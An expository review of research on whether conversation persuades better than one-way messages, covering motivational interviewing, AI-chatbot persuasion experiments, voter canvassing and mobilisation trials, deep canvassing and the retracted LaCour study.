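Miller took this part of his method from the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought that people feel free to explore and change when a therapist understands them accurately, is genuine, and regards them positively. Arguing against resistance leads people to defend themselves. In one experiment that Miller and Rose describe, clients were randomly assigned to one of two approaches, both used by the same counsellors. The counsellors confronted one group, and with the other they listened and drew out the clients' own concerns. Clients who were listened to voiced about half as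 much resistance and twice as much change talk.

Listening could also make matters worse. If Grace spends ten minutes explaining why the lane is a bad idea, she may simply think of more reasons to oppose it. In Miller and Rose's theory, this would count as sustain talk, which counsellors try to answer with empathy without encouraging more of it. A trial with problem drinkers supports the distinction, since motivational interviewing combined with personal feedback reduced heavy drinking more than nondirective counselling, in which the counsellor mainly listens.

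If listening does lower defences, it should help most with people who start out hostile, and the same argument should work better after the person being persuaded has talked than before. Some people will probably feel understood and like the listener more, yet keep their opinion. If that is the usual result, listening may be a poor way to persuade, even if it is a good way to make friends.

### Changing approach after seeing a reaction

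Tom begins with air pollution, and Grace glances back into the hall. He mentions the school crossing, and she steps outside to describe a near miss she saw there. He then talks only about the crossing. She never raises an objection, so he has to work out from her behaviour which subject matters to her.

In 1986, the marketing researchers Barton Weitz, Harish Sujan and Mita Sujan defined adaptive selling as changing sales behaviour during a customer interaction, or from one to the next, based on what the seller perceives about the situation. A good salesperson might show an engineer the specifications and a nervous first-time buyer the guarantee.

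Miller and Rose give an example of what can happen when a persuader does not adapt. In a trial with drug users, Miller's manual required therapists to present test results, and later to agree a plan, in a single session. Among the 72 per cent of clients who did well afterwards, commitment rose fairly steadily during the session. Among the others, it fell when the therapist presented the results and again when the therapist asked for commitment to a plan. Miller and Rose conclude that the therapists should have slowed down. But the researchers grouped clients by how they did later, so those whose commitment fell may have been less likely to succeed whatever the therapist did.

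Adapting is useful only if different people respond to different approaches. The advertising experiments found similar effects across parties, which is some evidence against this, but a persuader at the door can see differences between individuals that party labels miss. If those differences matter, persuaders who are free to adapt should do better than equally skilled persuaders who must follow the best single script. If they do no better, either people differ too little for adapting to help or persuaders misread people's reactions.

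### The pull of a partner who is present

Tom mentions that he lives two streets away and has been knocking on doors in the rain since nine. Grace says she supposes a bus lane wouldn't be the end of the world. She likes him and doesn't want to disappoint him, but she has learned nothing about bus lanes.

A placebo conversation does not fully control for social pull, because the control group's visitor isn't seeking their agreement about the lane. If social pull explains the results, weak arguments should work almost as well as strong ones when the visitor is likeable. People should also agree more in front of the visitor than in a later survey with no visible link to the visit, and the effect should shrink in a text chat, where the partner has no face or voice. Changes that still appear in separate surveys weeks later would count against this explanation, as would equally large effects from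 a partner people know is a machine.

Researchers find it hard to separate mechanisms such as likeability and answering objections, because a human persuader can hardly stop being likeable while answering objections. It is easier to instruct an AI system to use one approach at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares eight prompting strategies based on theories of persuasion.

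### Why thinking harder might make the change last

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a model of how long persuasion lasts, after noticing that some attitude changes persist while others soon disappear. They use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, including how it fits with what they already know. People elaborate more when they have both a reason to care and the ability to follow the arguments.

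Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion through careful thought the central route. On the peripheral route, people rely on simple cues, such as whether they like the speaker or how many arguments there are. The same material can persuade by either route. In one of their examples, an advertisement lists twenty reasons to buy a brand of cigarettes. Smokers over fifty may weigh the claims about tar, while teenagers who don't smoke may be briefly impressed by the number of reasons.

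Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitude changes through the central route last longer, affect behaviour more and withstand opposing arguments better. Someone who thinks about an argument compares it many times with what they know, which strengthens the connections between their beliefs and makes the new attitude easier to recall and defend. Someone who relies on a cue may link that cue to the position only once, so a campaign has to keep reminding them.

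The model is about persuasive messages in general, but there are good reasons to apply it to conversation. Tom is waiting for Grace's answer, which gives her a reason to think, and she can ask him to explain anything she doesn't follow. But planning her next reply may distract her from his argument. Thinking harder also doesn't always help the persuader, because it exposes the flaws in weak arguments as well as the strengths of good ones. People can also think in a biased way, looking mainly for objections.

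If conversation persuades by making people think, strong arguments should outperform weak ones by a wider margin in dialogue than in text, and retention should be higher after dialogue. Similar retention after both would suggest that the exchange did not lead to deeper thought. In an early test with AI persuaders, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interaction intended to increase elaboration was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

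Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenge the division of persuasion into two routes and argue for a single one. But on either account, a person can think carefully without a partner. If Grace expected the bus lane to halve the value of her house, she would probably study the leaflet closely, and any change of mind that followed should last.

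## The view that conversation mainly adds time, attention and information

Tom replied to Grace's worries, but his visit also kept her thinking about the bus lane for ten minutes, and she heard about the carers' bay, the permits and the school crossing. She probably spent thirty seconds on the leaflet before recycling it. If she now supports the lane, ten minutes with a good booklet might have had the same effect.

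On this third view, a conversation is mainly a way to deliver more persuasion, measured in minutes, words or claims. The case for this view is strong because it needs no special theory of dialogue. People who receive more good arguments and pay attention to them tend to change their views more, whether the arguments come on paper or from a visitor.

Most comparisons between conversations and texts don't match the two for time, attention and information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some British adults discussed a political issue with an AI system for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, while others read a 200-word message written by an AI model. The conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive with one model and 52 per cent with another, which implies that the message moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10. Reading 200 words takes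 about a minute, so the message had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect in about a tenth of the time. Because the conversation took so much longer, the comparison is weak evidence that the replies themselves mattered.

Conversations with AI systems can also contain a lot of text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that their AI persuaders averaged 294 words per reply over about six and a half turns. That is roughly 1,900 words per conversation, the length of a long article.

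### Taking the gap apart

Suppose the leaflet moves people like Grace by 1 point and Tom's visit moves them by 7. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of adding Tom's advantages over the leaflet one at a time.

| What Grace receives | Shift in support (points) | What the extra points measure |
|---|---|---|
| A leaflet with three facts | 1 | |
| A booklet with all twelve facts that Tom uses | 2.5 | Number of claims |
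| The booklet on a screen that stays locked for ten minutes | 3 | Minutes |
| The same, when she expects to discuss it afterwards | 4 | Attention |
| The same, with Tom named as the author after they have met | 4.5 | Source |
| A live conversation with Tom | 7 | Responsiveness |

Here responsiveness accounts for 2.5 of the 6 points between the leaflet and the visit. The other shares depend partly on the order of the steps. For example, ten minutes of locked time would add almost nothing to a leaflet that takes thirty seconds to read, but might add a lot to a booklet.

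In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the facts the same across three formats. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact, and presented one set to each participant as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. The software did not let anyone finish until all five facts had appeared. Afterwards, 79 per cent of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 per cent of the essay group. But 29 per cent of each of these two groups said they now intended to do more about it. This is weak evidence, because each group had 14 people and the participants judged their own change.

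The essay readers also had to stay on the page for a minimum time, which the paper gives as 60 seconds in one place and three minutes in another. The chats could last up to 25 minutes. A minimum time stops people from clicking straight past the text, but it equalises time spent only if it matches the length of the conversation. It also doesn't ensure that they read, since they can look at their phones until the button unlocks.

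Hackenburg and colleagues instead shortened the dialogue. They made an AI persuader write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, to match the elite debaters it was competing with. Its effect fell from roughly 14 points to 10 and its advantage over the debaters disappeared, even though the conversations had as many turns as before. It also made fewer checkable claims. This is good evidence that dose matters, but the AI wrote about four-fifths fewer words and lost less than a third of its effect. Either extra words bring rapidly diminishing returns or much of the effect comes from something else. The test also changed length and speed together, and people felt less understood by the restricted version, so the shorter replies may have been less responsive as well.

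Attention is harder to control than length, but *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) shows one way to do it. People read a message containing either two or six arguments, from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Some expected to discuss the message's topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likeability made no difference. The others were persuaded more by a likeable communicator. Expecting to discuss the topic was therefore enough to make people respond to the number of arguments, before any discussion took place.

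To check whether the apparent source explains a difference between text and dialogue, researchers can put the same name and label on both. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect people's values, did this with participants who were considering a dilemma. Some discussed it with an AI system instructed to stay neutral. The control group read an AI-written response in the same window, under the same "Thinking partner" subtitle, but had no box to type in. The control text combined material from several companies' models and was not a record of a real exchange, so its content could still differ from what the other group saw.

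A stricter test of responsiveness would have a second person read a real conversation. Tom talks to Grace, and Omar, a neighbour with similar opinions, reads the transcript. Omar gets the same words from the same person, but Tom's replies address Grace's worries. If Omar's opinion shifts as far as Grace's did, tailoring the replies to her added nothing. Researchers would need to ask both about their objections beforehand, because an answer about the nurse's parking would suit Omar equally well if he shared Grace's worry about a nurse.

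Even this test has a gap, because Omar never states his own opinion, and stating it might change his mind even if nobody replied. A third group could chat with a partner who sends prepared messages regardless of what participants type. But people quickly notice when someone ignores them, and their irritation could lead researchers to overestimate the effect of ordinary responsiveness.

One experiment casts some doubt on both explanations. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no policy questions. Half then discussed the questions over Telegram with a person or an AI system, and the others read a short paragraph on each question written by a person or an AI system. People who chatted changed 19 or 24 per cent of their answers, and people who read changed 18 or 21 per cent, depending on whether the messages came from a person or an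 AI system. The exchange and the extra time seem to have added little. However, each of the four groups had only 50 people, and nobody answered the questions twice without a message in between, so some people may simply have answered differently the second time.

### Who ends up in the conversation

Matching a conversation and a text on time, attention and information doesn't make the comparison fair if they reach different kinds of people. People who post an opinion online and invite replies are probably more willing than most to reconsider, as are people who open the door to a canvasser.

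Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could leave after two turns and still receive their fee. Those who stayed longer probably found the subject more interesting or the arguments more convincing. Longer conversations would therefore be linked to more persuasion even if the later turns had no effect. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers have to assign conversation length at random.

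Dropout during a chat can bias the results, as dropout from a follow-up survey can. Suppose 100 people have an average support for a policy of 50, and the ten strongest opponents, all at 0, leave halfway through a chat. The average among the remaining 90 is almost 56, although nobody has changed their mind. Opponents have much less opportunity to leave during a one-minute text.

In the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5 and 5 per cent of people dropped out after being matched with a partner. In two of them, people were more likely to leave conversations with human persuaders than AI or control conversations. The researchers estimated how much this could have biased the results using Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have lost the same share. Removing the people with the most favourable answers gives the lowest plausible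 effect, and even then AI was more persuasive than the humans. This check covers only people who began a conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that people who would never opt into one may respond differently.

The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland dealt with a similar problem in 1959. Laboratory experiments often found that a single message changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience or more. Surveys found that the media changed very few people's opinions, and in the Erie County study only about 5 per cent of voters changed position during the campaign. Hovland argued that the results were compatible because the two methods studied different situations. Experimenters make sure that everyone receives the message, including people who would normally avoid it. In ordinary life, audiences consist largely of people who already agree, so there are fewer people to persuade.

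Other differences widened the gap. Experimenters tended to choose subjects on which people held weak opinions, and they usually measured those opinions soon after the message. Surveys dealt with deeper convictions over longer periods, during which people also talked to friends and family. Survey researchers also had to rely on people's memories of what they had seen. *Experimental Designs for Political Communication Research* (Iyengar, 2008) cites experiments in which more than half of viewers could not recall a campaign advertisement thirty minutes after watching it.

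These errors of memory are not random, because likely voters pay more attention to campaigns and so remember more advertisements. According to Iyengar, surveys suggested that negative advertising encouraged people to vote, while experiments found that it discouraged them. When researchers adjusted the survey data for this difference in memory, the result reversed and agreed with the experiments.

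Hovland's explanation also applies to leaflets and chats. Leaflet trials usually take place in people's homes, where many leaflets go unread, while most chat experiments pay people to take part. Some of the difference in results between the two must come from the setting. Iyengar recommends designs that combine random assignment with choice. Researchers could randomly assign some people to a conversation or a text and let others choose, which would help show how much people who choose conversations differ from those who avoid them.

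### From one conversation to a whole population

Even a very persuasive conversation changes public opinion only if enough people have it. Four quantities determine the result:

average shift in a population = share offered × uptake × effect among those who engage × retention

Uptake is the share of people offered a message or conversation who engage with it. For example, a hypothetical campaign could offer every adult in a city either a short message or a ten-minute conversation.

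| | Short message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Share offered | 100% | 100% |
| Uptake | 60% | 1% |
| Effect among those who engage | 1 point | 10 points |
| Retention after a month | 40% | 40% |
| Average shift after a month | 0.24 points | 0.04 points |

The conversation is ten times as persuasive per person, but the message shifts the city's average six times as far because it reaches many more people. To match the message, either the conversation would have to move each participant 60 points or 6 per cent of people would have to accept it. Even if its effect never faded, the conversation would shift the average by only 0.1 points.

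Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. AI can make conversations cheap to offer, but people still have to accept them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the conditions in their experiments, where conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce with unpaid participants.

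One-way messages also have the advantage that people can receive them by accident, which rarely happens with a ten-minute political conversation. Bennett and Iyengar (2008), in *New Era of Minimal Effects*, suggest that perhaps half the audience for American network news in its heyday watched because of the entertainment programme that followed. As viewers gained more channels, much of this audience left, and network news lost more than 30 million viewers between 1968 and 2003. Advertisements still reach people who are waiting for something else.

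The formula has limits. A campaign may care more about a few thousand undecided voters than about the average, and a conversation with each of them might be worthwhile. The effect in the third term should also be measured among people who would accept the offer in ordinary life, not among volunteers paid to take part. The formula covers a single contact, but people may see a message or talk to a chatbot many times. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that one short article or video clip can have effects that last up to a week, but concluded that testing whether repeated doses of partisan media add up would require an unrealistic number of participants.

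### Whether the dose should count

Supporters of conversation can reasonably reply to the argument about dose that getting people to spend time on a subject is part of what conversation does. Hardly anyone would read a 1,900-word leaflet about a bus lane, but talking to Tom might get Grace to spend ten minutes on the subject. Locking the screen equalises the time only by forcing people to read for longer than they normally would. Merely expecting a discussion made Chaiken's readers take more account of the number of arguments. People talking to AI systems could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average.

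A campaign choosing between leaflets and visits would therefore be mistaken to subtract the effect of the extra time and information that visits provide. Subtracting it is useful for other decisions, such as whether an AI system needs to converse or could persuade as well with a long article that people were already willing to read.

The time that makes a conversation persuasive also gives people a reason to refuse it, so a comparison with one-way messages should count both the benefit of that time and the people who refuse. An experiment could measure both by offering a random half of a population a conversation and the other half a text with the same facts, then surveying everyone, including those who ignored the offer.

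## Does a visit at the door move voters more than mail or phone calls?

Campaigns knock on doors to get their supporters to vote or to change whom people support. Personal contact is clearly better than ordinary mail at getting people to vote, but experiments have found little evidence that it is better at changing whom they vote for.

### Getting people to vote

In *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, Gerber and Green (2000) randomly varied which of about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, received visits, letters or phone calls before the November 1998 election. The messages encouraged people to vote without favouring a candidate.

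Mann and Haenschen (2024) list the experiment's results in *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience*. Visits raised turnout by 8.4 percentage points among people reached, and letters raised it by 0.5 points among people mailed. Calls from a commercial phone bank appeared to lower turnout by 1.9 points, but the margin of error was nearly 5 points either way. The experiment caused some dispute, and *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, lists a later correction to the data, but the main finding held up. J-PAL reports that in six further canvassing experiments, canvassers reached between 14 and 45 per cent of households, and turnout among those reached rose by 7.1 points.

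*Want Higher Turnout?* (Roll Call, 2004) reported that Green told a group of activists that year that visits raised turnout by 7 to 12 points. He said they cost about $19 a vote, compared with as much as $200 for mail and some phone banks. Estimates have fallen since. *Getting Out the Vote Is Tougher Than You Think*, by Gerber and Gregory Huber, gives an average of 4.3 points from 51 canvassing experiments. The early experiments were mostly small, and their results ranged from almost nothing in Raleigh to 14 points in Bridgeport and St. Paul, so the first averages were probably rough.

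Green and Gerber have pooled these experiments in successive editions of their handbook *Get Out the Vote*, the fifth of which appeared in 2024. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen re-analysed the 240 American experiments from the 2019 edition. They analysed midterm and presidential elections, where voters hear from many campaigns, separately from quieter ones such as primaries and local contests.

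The table shows their averages in percentage points of turnout. The last column gives the estimated effect per person targeted, using the high end of the contact rates they consider realistic: 30 per cent for visits, 12 per cent for volunteer calls and 6 per cent for paid calls.

| Contact | Quieter elections | Midterm and presidential elections | Per person targeted, midterm and presidential |
|---|---|---|---|
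| Visit | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Call from a volunteer | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Call from a paid caller | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Recorded call | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary letter | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Letter applying social pressure | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The first two columns of numbers exaggerate the advantage of visits. The figures for visits and live calls cover only the people who answered, while those for letters and recorded calls cover everyone on the list. If one person in ten read an ordinary letter before a midterm, an effect of 0.28 points per recipient would mean 2.8 points per reader, almost as much as a visit. Per person targeted, visits still have about three times the effect of ordinary letters.

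Letters that apply social pressure raise turnout more per person targeted than visits do. They remind people that voting is a duty or that officials record who votes, or tell them how many of their neighbours turned out. In a 2006 primary in Michigan, they raised turnout by 5.2 percentage points among everyone who was sent one. To match the average letter of this kind before a midterm or presidential election, canvassers would have to reach 45 per cent of their targets, but they usually reach 25 to 30 per cent. Since a letter can do this, a visit may raise turnout mainly because people feel obliged to vote once someone has asked them in person, and replies fitted to the individual may have little to do with it.

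The phone experiments come closer to testing the effect of conversation, because a recording cannot reply, a commercial caller usually reads from a script, and a volunteer may chat. In *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout*, Nickerson studied eight volunteer campaigns in six cities in 2000 and 2001. The calls raised turnout by 3.8 percentage points, at $26 a vote, and he argues that even brief calls work if they are personal enough. In the pooled figures, volunteers had two to three times the effect of paid callers, which fits his argument.

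These comparisons don't prove it, though. The volunteers and the paid callers mostly worked in different elections and called different people. Community organisations ran many of the volunteer campaigns, so the volunteers may have had more in common with the voters. The figures for recorded calls come from only seven experiments, two of them in midterm or presidential years. Many of the phone experiments are also old, and people now answer far fewer calls from strangers.

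### Changing whom people support

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) is the strongest evidence that conversation alone is not enough to change how people vote. Kalla and Broockman began by pooling 40 earlier field experiments and similar studies of real American campaigns that had used visits, calls, letters, leaflets, and television and online advertisements.

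Contact within two months of a general election had an average effect on the vote of 0.13 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55. On that estimate, a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the people it contacts, or one in 175 at the most optimistic. The experiments that assigned whole precincts to treatment and used the official count, which avoids any problem with surveys, found an average effect of −0.02 points.

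The older studies provided little evidence about conversation in particular. Only eight had tested calls or visits close to an election. Their average effect was −2 points, but the true effect could have been anywhere from −5 to about 1. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO labour federation. Seven were randomised experiments. The other two compared how opinions changed over time among voters canvassers had reached and voters they had not.

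In the experiments, voters first answered long online surveys, and canvassers then visited them for either a persuasive or a placebo conversation. In the persuasive conversation, the canvasser began by asking which issue mattered most to the voter and their family. The canvasser then asked which candidate the voter preferred, introduced Working America as independent of the parties, and explained the candidates' records on the relevant issue. Canvassers adapted the conversation, at least a little, to what the voter had said.

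In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, door-to-door visits had almost no average effect on support for the endorsed candidates. The estimate was −0.005 standard deviations, a drop of about a quarter of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

Poor canvassing probably does not explain why the organisation failed to change how people voted in a presidential year. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43 per cent more than past experiments would predict. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the great majority of the voters had received no other persuasive visit.

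### Two exceptions

Kalla and Broockman did find effects in two unusual circumstances. One was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately. In four studies, researchers measured opinions again later, and in three of those the campaign also repeated the same kind of contact close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

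| Race and type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate, visits | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, visits | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are clearly different from zero. The effects of visits faded much as those of letters and advertisements did, which counts against the idea that people remember a conversation better because they had to think during it. The Philadelphia effect may have lasted longer, but the final week's estimate of 9 points was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

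The other circumstance was a candidate with an unusually unpopular position, opposed by a campaign that had spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group surveyed voters, identified those who shared its view, and sent them a letter saying that the incumbent did not. Support shifted by 3.9 points. The group achieved this by choosing whom to write to, without any conversation about the candidate.

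Working America tried something similar in 2016, using its early experiments to decide whom to visit later. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners, reports a gain over ordinary targeting of 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. But the later studies in Ohio and North Carolina were not randomised, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the exceptions near election day could be flukes.

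Canvassing could also backfire with some voters. In North Carolina, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards his Democratic opponent and white voters moved away. The canvassers' organisation responded by removing many white voters from its list.

### Studies that found movement or harm

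In an experiment that Jared Barton, Marco Castillo and Ragan Petrie published in 2014, a candidate for local office knocked on doors. The estimated effect on the vote was 20.7 points, by far the largest clear gain among the general-election studies that Kalla and Broockman pooled, but the uncertainty ranged from almost zero to 41 points. Mann and Haenschen also report that turnout fell 7.7 points among the people visited. If those who stayed home were mostly opponents, the candidate's share of the vote could have risen without anybody changing their mind.

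*Unresponsive, Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016), a study of persuasion in Wisconsin during the 2008 presidential election, found signs that visits reduced support for the candidate they promoted. Kalla and Broockman give the study's estimates as −9.4 points for visits, 7.5 for calls and 0.3 for mail. The estimates for visits and calls are very uncertain, and the range for visits just includes zero, but a large gain from visits is very unlikely. The visits also made infrequent voters less willing to answer the follow-up survey, so the survey may have missed the people the canvassers annoyed most.

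Vincent Pons's French experiment, *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018), is the most serious challenge to Kalla and Broockman's conclusion. During François Hollande's 2012 presidential campaign, volunteers knocked on about five million doors. Pons randomised which precincts they visited, so he could measure the visits' effect using official results. The visits did not affect turnout but raised Hollande's vote share, and Pons credits them with about a quarter of Hollande's winning margin in the second round.

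That margin was a little over 3 points, so a quarter of it is about 0.8 points. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 0.4 per cent of voters must have switched. Volunteers spoke to only a minority of the electorate, so the effect per conversation must have been several times larger, and well above the American average. The effect also persisted in later elections.

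### What might explain the difference

Kalla and Broockman attribute their result to party labels. By the last weeks of a general election, they argue, most voters have already heard what they care to know about the candidates and can infer from the label which one they would probably prefer. American voters' opinions increasingly line up with their party, so few have a reason to vote for the other party's candidate. If this is right, even a more skilful persuader, human or AI, would gain little in the final weeks of such a race.

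Contact seems to work better when the ballot carries no party label. Its average effect was 3.2 points in ballot measure campaigns, with a range from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries it was 4.5 points, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

In a single North Carolina campaign, the flyers that canvassers left about the governor's race shifted support by 0.07 standard deviations, and those about a nonpartisan seat on the state Supreme Court shifted it by 0.18. The difference is suggestive, but it could be chance, and people may have had the flyers in front of them when they answered the survey. The flyers were one-way messages, although canvassers left them just after talking to voters about other races.

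Party labels can't be the whole explanation, because French voters had them too. Visits by Hollande's campaign also worked in a national race, during the campaign, and their effect did not fade as the early American effects did. French voters may have been less attached to their parties than Americans were in 2016, or Hollande's campaign may have been better at finding undecided voters. The American experiments can't show which explanation is right.

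The effect of a visit may also depend on who makes it. In a primary that Kevin Arceneaux studied, visits from the candidate shifted votes by 42 points and visits from volunteers by 18, but the margins of error were so wide that the two effects may not differ. A candidate's visit may flatter voters or show them something about the candidate that a volunteer couldn't. However, studies in Britain and Italy found smaller effects, and candidates have time to visit only a limited number of homes.

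The effect of scripts is harder to judge because none of these experiments compared a scripted conversation about a candidate with an open one. Working America's canvassers asked about the voter's concerns but then delivered prepared information. They did not try to find out why someone preferred the other candidate, so the script left out much of what ought to make dialogue persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which canvassers and voters exchange personal stories, departs much further from the usual script, and Kalla and Broockman suggest it might work better.

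### How far visits beat mail

When Kalla and Broockman combined their own studies with earlier ones, calls and visits close to a general election had an average effect on vote choice of 0.58 points, with a range from −0.50 to 1.66. Letters, advertisements and other impersonal contact had an average effect of 0.28 points, with a range from −0.27 to 0.83. The 0.3-point gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and both ranges include zero.

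The gap between conversation and mail looks wider on ballot measures. In one study, letters about twelve measures had effects between −0.25 and 2.8 points. In another, calls and visits about five measures had effects between 3.0 and 6.3 points. An Ohio canvass about collective bargaining rights moved voters 6.5 points. Talking to people may therefore work about twice as well as writing to them when no party label is available, but these were different campaigns on different subjects, and the figures for letters include people who threw them away.

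If a campaign uses 1,000 conversations before a midterm to get supporters to vote, an effect of about 3 points brings roughly 30 extra votes, provided that everyone it mobilises is on its side. If it uses them to persuade, an effect of 0.58 points makes about six people switch sides, which improves its margin by about 12 votes. Mobilising is therefore the better use of a canvasser unless the campaign has run out of supporters who might stay at home.

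Canvassers would need to try to reach about 3,300 people to have those 1,000 conversations, which would produce 30 extra votes. Ordinary letters to the same 3,300 people would produce about nine extra votes, and letters that apply social pressure would produce about 46.

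## What deep canvassing does and which part of it works

In most campaign visits, the canvasser mainly delivers information. In deep canvassing, the canvasser and voter exchange personal stories without judgement for about ten minutes. Fleischer, Keating and colleagues say in *Deep Canvassing Primer*, a guide from April 2016, that a conventional canvasser hurries through a script in under 30 seconds. Even a good one usually takes less than two minutes and does most of the talking. In a deep canvass, the voter talks more than the canvasser and draws the conclusions.

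### A deep canvass step by step

This invented example follows the method that canvassers used in a trial on immigration. Ana knocks on Frank's door unannounced and checks that he is the person on her list. She asks how he feels, from 0 to 10, about giving legal status to people whose parents brought them to the United States illegally as children. Frank says 3. People who would answer no to a yes-or-no question can use the scale to show some doubt. Ana asks what matters to him on each side. He says that people should obey the law, but that it seems harsh to punish someone for what their parents did.

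Ana doesn't argue, even when Frank makes a hostile remark about immigrants. She tells him about a school friend who came from Mexico at age three. Then she asks about a time when someone showed him compassion when he needed it. Frank describes a foreman who kept his job open while he was in hospital. Ana asks what that meant to him and whether it relates to her friend's situation. She hopes he will make the connection himself and say it aloud.

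She returns to the policy only after this. She corrects some common misconceptions, explains why she supports the change, and asks whether the conversation has affected his view. Frank says he is now a 5. Some programmes also show voters a short video with arguments from both sides, and canvassers commonly ask for a second rating afterwards.

Frank may just be being polite, so the trials measure opinions in separate online surveys, days to months later.

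Fleischer and colleagues suggested several reasons why the method might work, most of which depend on voters telling their own stories. As in motivational interviewing, voters may persuade themselves as they talk, perhaps to relieve cognitive dissonance. Remembering a time when others judged them may also help them imagine the position of a group they dislike, which psychologists call analogic perspective-taking. In this account, the canvasser's story mainly makes the voter comfortable enough to talk. Later experiments have mostly produced evidence against this account.

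### The study that *Science* retracted

Activists at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method while canvassing on same-sex marriage, after Californians voted in 2008 to ban it through Proposition 8. They borrowed from a long tradition of one-to-one conversations in community and labour organising.

In December 2014, *Science* published what looked like strong evidence that such conversations worked. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student, and Donald Green, co-author of the New Haven turnout experiment, reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser greatly improved feelings towards gay people for more than a year.

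David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, wanted to extend the study. LaCour and Green had reported that 12 per cent of the voters they invited joined their survey, and that nearly 90 per cent of those returned for later rounds. Far fewer people responded to Broockman and Kalla's pilot. When they called the survey firm they believed had done the original work, it had no record of the project or of the employee they asked for.

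*Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) listed eight problems with the data. Voters had supposedly rated their feelings towards gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100. The first round of ratings was statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, although the voters supposedly all came from Los Angeles County. Later rounds looked like the first round with random noise added. The voters whom canvassers had reached also had the same attitudes as those they had missed, whereas the two groups usually differ in real experiments.

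Green asked *Science* to retract the article, and it did so on 28 May 2015. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) wrote that LaCour had misrepresented payments to participants and the study's funding, and had not produced the original survey data. She did not call the data fabricated, and LaCour did not agree to the retraction. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, he denied the accusations but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed. Green later told Retraction Watch that the case involved "fabricated data" grafted onto an existing dataset (*10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*, 2025).

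The retraction left campaigners without evidence either way, since invented data cannot show that a method fails any more than that it works.

### A real test in South Florida

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Activists from the Los Angeles center and SAVE, a local group, feared a backlash and decided to canvass voters. Broockman and Kalla measured the results in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016).

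The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 completed what looked like a general opinion survey. They randomly assigned half of the respondents to a conversation about transgender people and half to a placebo conversation about recycling. Across the two groups, 501 people came to the door. The 56 canvassers, 15 of whom were transgender, asked people about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences.

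The conversations raised people's ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The improvement lasted through the last of four follow-up surveys, three months later. It appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, and whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

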